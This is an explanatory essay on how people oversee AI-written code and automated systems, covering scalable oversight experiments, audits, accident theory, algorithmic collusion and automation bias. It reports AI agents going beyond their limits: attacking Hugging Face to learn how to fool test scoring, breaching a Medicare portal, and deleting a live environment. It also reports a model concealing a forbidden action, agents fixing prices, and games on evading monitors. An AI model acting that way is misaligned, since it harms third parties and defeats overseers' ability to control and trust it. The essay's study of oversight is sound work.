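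Most of this code still got a human review. The review rate for pull requests with no detectable AI use held at about 80%, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though that gap disappears when every contributor counts equally. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. In the formula, s barely changed, but the attention that d depends on seems to have declined. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though, since reviewers also have less to say about cleaner code.

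The drop in review was much sharper for 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% later. The later figure was about 40% when Bodkin and colleagues counted only projects that were active throughout.

Other studies of open-source projects disagree about how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although developers merged them faster. He and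 colleagues likewise found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests at their company, after adjusting for size. Reviewers do not seem to approve AI-written code without scrutiny as a rule, but there is more of it than they can review.

### When the work waits for people

A firm that can't review everything doesn't have to release what it hasn't reviewed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools becomes finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

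Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more "commits", the small saved changes that make up a project. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The gap between code written and software released was even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) by 65% and releases by 20%.

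Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. A simplified version of their model shows how poor. Let X be the amount of code and L the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

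Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If L stays the same, doubling X raises finished output Y by only 21%, and no increase in X can raise Y by more than 26%.

App users benefited even less. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

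This is mildly reassuring, because much of the extra code apparently never reaches the public. But the study could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and did not cover software that firms build for internal use. A bottleneck also gives managers a reason to remove the step that causes it. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and the waiting time for many of them fell.

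### Research on AI itself

AI companies have taken this furthest, using their own products. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

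Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

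There is less information about how many agents run at once. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception", looking only when something seems wrong. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as placing Anthropic one stage below this and "pushing toward" it. This describes a way of working and does not give a count of agents.

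All these figures come from the company itself, and outsiders can't easily check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Doubling the rate of progress with about eight times as much code resembles the drop-off that Demirer and colleagues found, although the two figures measure different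 things over different periods.

People still have plenty to do. METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people must step in when the systems cannot finish a task. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* says that Claude remains much weaker at judging which problems are worth working on.

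OpenAI reports how often its staff have to intervene, broken down by the length of the task. Frequent intervention is good evidence that the machines are not yet autonomous, but weaker evidence that people understand what the machines are doing. Bodkin and colleagues note that someone may intervene after reading the code and finding the fault, or may just see a bad result and tell the agent to try again. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described having days when everything breaks and not knowing why. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who are as likely as anyone to understand the work.

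Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as prominent academics, argue that as people leave AI research, they could lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. The loss of opportunity follows fairly directly from the arithmetic above, while the loss of expertise depends on how well people keep their skills without practice.

Missed errors may also matter more in AI research than in other software work. The formula for M counts each error separately, as if a fault in one item had no effect on the next. In AI research, a fault in the training data or code can end up in the model that writes the next batch of code, which raises e in all later work, or in the model that reviews it, which lowers d. Bodkin and colleagues add that such faults are expensive to remove, because the company has to retrain the model, and that the company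 may never detect them.

### Machines that help people review machines

The main countermeasure is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for using limited human attention to supervise systems that may be better than people at the task. In practice, AI systems usually do part of the checking.

The simplest version is an AI critic, a model that reads code written by another model and points out possible faults. A person then checks the critic's claims, which takes less time than searching the whole program because confirming that a particular line divides by zero is easier than finding that line. In the worked example, suppose a critic reads all 800 changes and catches 60% of the faults, while people carefully inspect a random half. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the people's, the number of faults that get through falls from 24 a week to about 10. The gain shrinks if they tend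 to overlook the same faults, and a critic built on the model that wrote the code might well share its blind spots.

Such critics are already in wide use. HotHardware reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, and AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. The most useful thing to know about these reviewers is their detection rate, but He and colleagues say that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them.

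*Debate* is meant for questions that a judge could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in turn, each trying to expose mistakes in the other's case. The judge, who may know much less than either debater, reads the transcript and decides who is right. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent, so the judge has to assess only the steps in dispute. Earlier experiments found that access to stronger debaters can make a weaker judge more accurate.

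Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", usually the weaker model, and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

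p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini and plotted these against its general rating. They expected a line that is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, then levels off once better play is impossible.

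The effect of greater capability differed between games. In debates over a set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a second game, Houdini hid a harmful function in a program and the Guard looked for it. Houdini gained more from extra capability than the Guard did, because stronger models more often produced hidden functions that worked, but they were no better at concealing the ones that worked.

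Engels and colleagues then asked what happens when people try to bridge a large gap in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Two checks that each work 80% of the time both work only 64% of the time. For an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

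- **Debate:** 51.7%
- **Mafia**, a party game in which the Guards try to identify a secret killer among the players: 13.5%
- **Hidden code:** 10.0%
- **Wargame**, in which a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping: 9.4%

The chances fall further as the gap grows. Even the result for debate is poor, because a judge who tossed a coin would get half of all two-sided debates right. The estimates come from curves fitted to crude games between models that are now old. The hidden functions, for instance, were often obvious to a human reader. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The large differences between tasks are more informative, because a company could try to make its reviews resemble debate more than the search for hidden code.

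The overseers in these games were also AI models, with no limit on how many cases they could handle, so the experiments test whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system but don't address the shortage of human time. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request is a step in that direction, but nobody has shown that it keeps the people in charge well informed. Chan and colleagues also call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

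### Checking the reviewers by sample

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly through *comprehension audits*. Independent experts would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. For every important part of the work, at least one person would need to be able to explain what it does, how it can fail and why the team built it that way. If nobody could, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

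The attraction of sampling is that the number of audits need not grow with output. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that k randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits will find at least one failure with 99% probability, whether the company has a hundred projects or ten thousand. Random audits can thus reveal that a company has widely lost track of its own work, even though they leave most individual faults in place. Catching the problem early takes many more audits: at a failure rate of 5%, the same confidence requires 90.

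No AI company has yet tried the scheme. Auditors would need long access to a company's secrets and as much expertise as its own researchers, and few people have that expertise. As long as companies take part voluntarily, auditors may also hesitate to fail them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand what they approve.

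## When interacting systems become too complex to understand

There are two separate obstacles to understanding automated systems. *Model opacity* is the difficulty of working out how a single AI model reached an output, since its workings consist of billions of numbers set by training, not written by hand. *System opacity* arises when people understand each part of a system but can't predict what the parts will do together. Because of system opacity, a company could pass a comprehension audit on every part of its research and still be surprised when the parts run together. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash had no model opacity, since its rule fits in one sentence, but nobody foresaw what it would do in a market full of other programs.

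Systems quickly become harder to understand as they grow. A system of 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other and more than a million possible groups of two or more. Engineers can test each of the 20 parts on its own, but only a small sample of the groups.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires, among other things, subsystems whose goals fit together, so people can lose control of something they care about when ordinary programs combine badly.

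*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. In December 2025, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The paper says the system was working as designed, while Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions. These accounts are compatible, because an agent that favours drastic repairs does little harm without such permissions, and most engineers who had them would not have used them that way.

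### Reading a single model

Interpretability research tries to make models less opaque by working out what the numbers inside them do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

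Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, which people can read much more easily. But this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers added hints to test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time when it had used one.

By 2026 these methods were useful for investigation but could not explain a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview that April described internal signals associated with concealment that were active while the model covered up a forbidden action. Auditors can use such signals to decide where to look. But even a complete account of one model would not be enough to predict what a thousand copies will do when they exchange messages.

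### Perrow's normal accidents

Engineers worked with systems they could not fully understand long before language models. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. The reactor heated up, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. It should have closed seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Perrow stressed that all this took about 13 seconds.

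Each fault was minor, and the plant had a backup for most of them, but together they caused trouble. Reactor pressure was falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level in a connected tank was rising, which suggested too much water. The operators had learned in training to fear an overfull system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and by then the core was badly damaged.

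Perrow thought two properties made such accidents possible. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that faults spread rapidly, as in the flash crash. He classified industries by both properties.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
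|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most assembly lines | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Surprises arrive faster than people can work them out only in the systems in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which combine unexpected interactions with rapid failure. Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but a problem such as a timetable mix-up can wait a few days. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers understand fairly well how it would do so.

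Perrow was pessimistic about the usual remedies. Adding an alarm or backup also adds a part that can interact with the rest. Operators need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately. He doubted that one organisation could provide both, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

### High reliability and Sagan's test

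A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. On American aircraft carriers, jets land within about a minute of each other on a crowded deck, among fuel and explosives, with a young crew that changes constantly. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than one would expect in those conditions.

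The group found a strict hierarchy that loosened when the pace rose, with decisions moving to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior person on deck could halt a landing, and would not be punished for a false alarm. Several people watched the same operation and talked about it continually, and crews trained all the time. The crews switched between central control and improvisation as conditions changed, which directly answers Perrow's point about organisation.

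In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other using the American nuclear arsenal, which had gone decades without an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental war. He reasoned that if Perrow's theory could explain events even there, that would be strong evidence for it. Sagan searched military records for close calls and found many more than the official history suggested.

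In one case, in January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, the site of a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. The crew was monitoring the station so that, if headquarters lost contact with it, they could report whether it was still there. If the plane had hit the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it might have in a surprise attack, so the safeguard had created a new way for a false alarm to occur. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes, which limited how much anyone could learn from them.

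Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible, and that the two theories were not rivals. Their reply has some merit, because a long list of near misses without a catastrophe can support either theory, depending on whether one credits the organisation or luck. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how often accidents should happen.

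For automated systems, the Berkeley research is perhaps most useful for showing what reliability requires. Aircraft carrier crews practise the same operations for months with equipment whose behaviour they know, and they have spare people whose job is to watch. A company that replaces its AI model several times a year and adds agents to save labour has little time to learn how its system behaves and few spare people to watch it.

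### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Researchers can test system opacity more cleanly with markets than with accidents, because they can rerun a simulated market thousands of times. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

In their basic simulation, two firms repeatedly set prices for similar products, and each leaves the decision to a simple learning program. The program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the last price that each firm charged. For every combination it stores an estimate Q of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s. After each round it updates that estimate:

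Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate in that situation across all prices p′. The weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. Each program therefore keeps a table of 3,375 numbers, which anyone can print out and read. It has no instruction to cooperate, no way to send messages and no information that a rival exists. It often tries random prices at first, but does so less over time.

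Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π_actual − π_competition) / (π_monopoly − π_competition),

which is 0 if the firms earn what they would under normal competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist. Over a wide range of settings, Δ came out between about 0.7 and 0.9. It was lower with more firms but still above 0.5 with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to about their earlier levels. This retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels deter price cuts the same way, but nobody had designed these programs to retaliate.

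The main objection is that the programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,000 years. Firms could train the programs in simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggested, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. Newer software weakens the objection. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

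Evidence from real shops comes mainly from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied prices from around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and with quicker responses to rivals. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt it.

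According to their 2020 working paper, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but did not raise them at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose by about 28% when both did. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted it.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software simply finds better prices, because a station with no rival should gain from that too. The pattern is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, but it doesn't prove that they did. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and never saw the programs at work, and two stations that bought from the same supplier might have received similar strategies ready-made. Such a case is also difficult to address under competition law, which mostly forbids agreements,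 because the managers may have agreed to nothing and may not know why their margins rose.

### Markets of AI agents

Language-model agents can negotiate in ordinary words, so they can interact in many more ways. To study these interactions, Microsoft researchers built a simulated economy called Magentic Marketplace, which they released in November 2025. A typical experiment had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as a restaurant meal with particular dishes and facilities, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid.

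When given a short list of suitable businesses, the best models got customers close to the best possible outcome. They did much worse when they had to search among many options themselves. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, even though nobody had told the customer agents to reward speed. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. In a real market, businesses would soon discover this habit and compete to answer first, so a quirk that looks harmless in one agent could lower quality across the market.

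Two later experiments were less controlled but are suggestive. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a simulation in which agents run competing vending machines. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. The collusion was easy to spot because the agents arranged it in plain English.

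In the other experiment, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. It reported in April 2026 that the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some employees had a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got better prices, but the people with the weaker one did not seem to notice that they had done worse. They could see their own deals but not the ones a better agent would have made.

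These markets were small or artificial, and the models have since changed, so the exact numbers will not apply to other markets or newer models. Such simulations are a cheap countermeasure that can expose a bad interaction before it costs anyone money, but they reveal only interactions between the agents someone thought to include.

### How long developers took to notice

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity problems when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later identified about 1,200 agents that had used an unsanctioned message board and sent about 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of these agents went on to join the attack.

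The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before that, another internal team had seen an agent using the board. Staff had therefore noticed parts of the behaviour well before the attack, but did not recognise what those parts belonged to.

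An explanation came later still, when OpenAI's report and the outside analysis were published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the peak. The outside analysis covered only one week of events. From the agents' written reasoning, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Most of the raw material was readable text, but reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person almost five working weeks. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

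In the other case the delay was much longer, though only one agent seems to have been involved. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it e-mailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff read the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September.

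| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act | From 8 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Time until OpenAI knows | 12 days | Up to 54 days |
| The other side learns of a breach | By 16 July | 11 September |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the Australian inquiry will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

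Complexity explains only part of these delays. Leaving an e-mail unread for a day and a half is an ordinary office failure, and OpenAI says some early signals before the Hugging Face attack could have led to a quicker response. But in both cases, the developer needed days or weeks just to find in its own records what an agent could do in hours.

### Checking a result that nobody understands

People can sometimes verify a machine's work even when they can't follow it, most clearly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, mostly written by a model it had not made public. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

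Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and a long technical paper can take years to review. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, one of which had a formal check.

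In a formal check, a program verifies the proof instead of a human reader. A person or an AI system first translates the theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from basic axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and a finished proof contains none. OpenAI published solutions to ten older problems in August 2026, and the accompanying files contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

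A person can use the kernel to check a proof without understanding the argument. Unlike the judge of a debate in scalable oversight, the kernel is unaffected by persuasive text, so it rejects any wrong step in a formal proof. Verification can also be fast. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its disputed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17.

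People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is much less work than reading the proof, but mistakes can be easy to miss. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include negatives. A theorem that uses such a subtraction may look like a famous conjecture but actually be a different and far easier statement. Lee notes that AI-generated formalisations have had problems before, including the one for Navier–Stokes.

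Much of the October release had no formal check. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one argument had a wrong sign and two other papers depended on it. It corrected 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but worried about errors in those without a Lean proof.

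Even a perfect certificate establishes only that one statement is true, and people usually want more from a proof. Someone who understands the argument can also guess which similar statements are true, where the method will fail and what else it might solve. The certificate offers a kind of oversight without comprehension, since it lets people catch wrong results before anyone relies on them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI made a similar point when they called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work.

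### Why markets and wars rarely allow such a check

Formal verification works well in mathematics because the statement is exact, the rules never change, and mathematicians can wait for the check to finish before using a result. Some software meets these conditions. Engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system cores match their specifications. A broker could in principle prove that its order router will never exceed a set limit, which would have helped Knight Capital a great deal.

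Correct behaviour is much harder to define for a whole market than for a single program. The selling program of May 2010 would have passed a formal check, because it followed the rule its users set. The damage came from how other traders responded, which no specification of the program covered. A regulator might try to write a rule for the entire market, such as "no price falls 10% without news", but would then have to define news and model every trader. Traders would also change their strategies in response.

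In war, the missing information is often about the world outside the computer. Even a proof that targeting software applies its criteria exactly as written could not show that the man in a photograph is a combatant or that a building is empty, because the evidence may be old, mistaken or planted by the enemy. Commanders cannot always delay a decision until someone has checked it. They mostly have to rely on a person's judgement of the machine's recommendation, often with little time and no independent way to find out whether it is right.

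## Why human supervisors miss errors and lose skill

When no one can prove that a machine's recommendation is right, the last safeguard is usually a person who watches the machine and takes over if it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why almost nobody can do this job well, using examples mostly from chemical plants and similar industries.

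She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, mainly watching for faults and dealing with them. These are the hardest tasks, and the operator no longer gets practice for them from routine work.

A skilled operator can move a chemical process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice again, and will have to take over just when something unusual is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act without that knowledge or spend some of the time available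 acquiring it.

As with Samuel's checkers program, the operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the company probably installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

### Attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signals from submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in one-second steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and people had to press a key when they saw this. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth prevented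 it by alternating half-hours of watching and rest, or by telling people immediately whether they had caught or missed a signal.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's clock results don't fully support this, since tired watchers still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps. But they had a dozen jumps to catch every half-hour, whereas the operator of a reliable machine may wait months for a fault.

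People also miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. For the same reason, people tend to monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is. Bainbridge noted that automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to offset.

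A worse monitor doesn't necessarily make the system less safe. If the tools in Wolfe's experiment stood for machine errors, people would miss 35 errors in every thousand cases with the error-prone machine and only 3 with the reliable one. Designs are dangerous when they rely on the monitor to catch nearly all of the remaining errors, especially if those errors are catastrophic.

### Trust

Automation bias can lead people to make errors of omission, where they do nothing because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when good evidence supports it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that earlier research found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

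Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how this kind of reliance depends on what people know about AI. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture and compare features such as the tail and wing tips. After answering, most received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

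People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve measures how much participants relied on advice, which was often sensible because many of the suggestions were correct. Its upper end is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants believed the adviser was well trained, they deferred to a human slightly more often than to an AI, so part of the effect may be ordinary respect for advice.

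In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could show that the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and accuracy in practice rounds.

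Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but they could not test this. The gap could also arise because the army selects its cadets, or because the public had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The two groups were about equally likely to keep their first answer when the AI's advice was correct, which the researchers counted as algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this count seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so it probably exaggerates the aversion.

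Unlike the two surveys, a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues used a working AI model. In the trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored about 73%. Those who received only correct suggestions scored about 85%. The trial was small, and the model is now old. The planted errors were also far more common than a good model's errors would be, and the research on attention suggests that rarer errors would be harder to catch.

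### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop").

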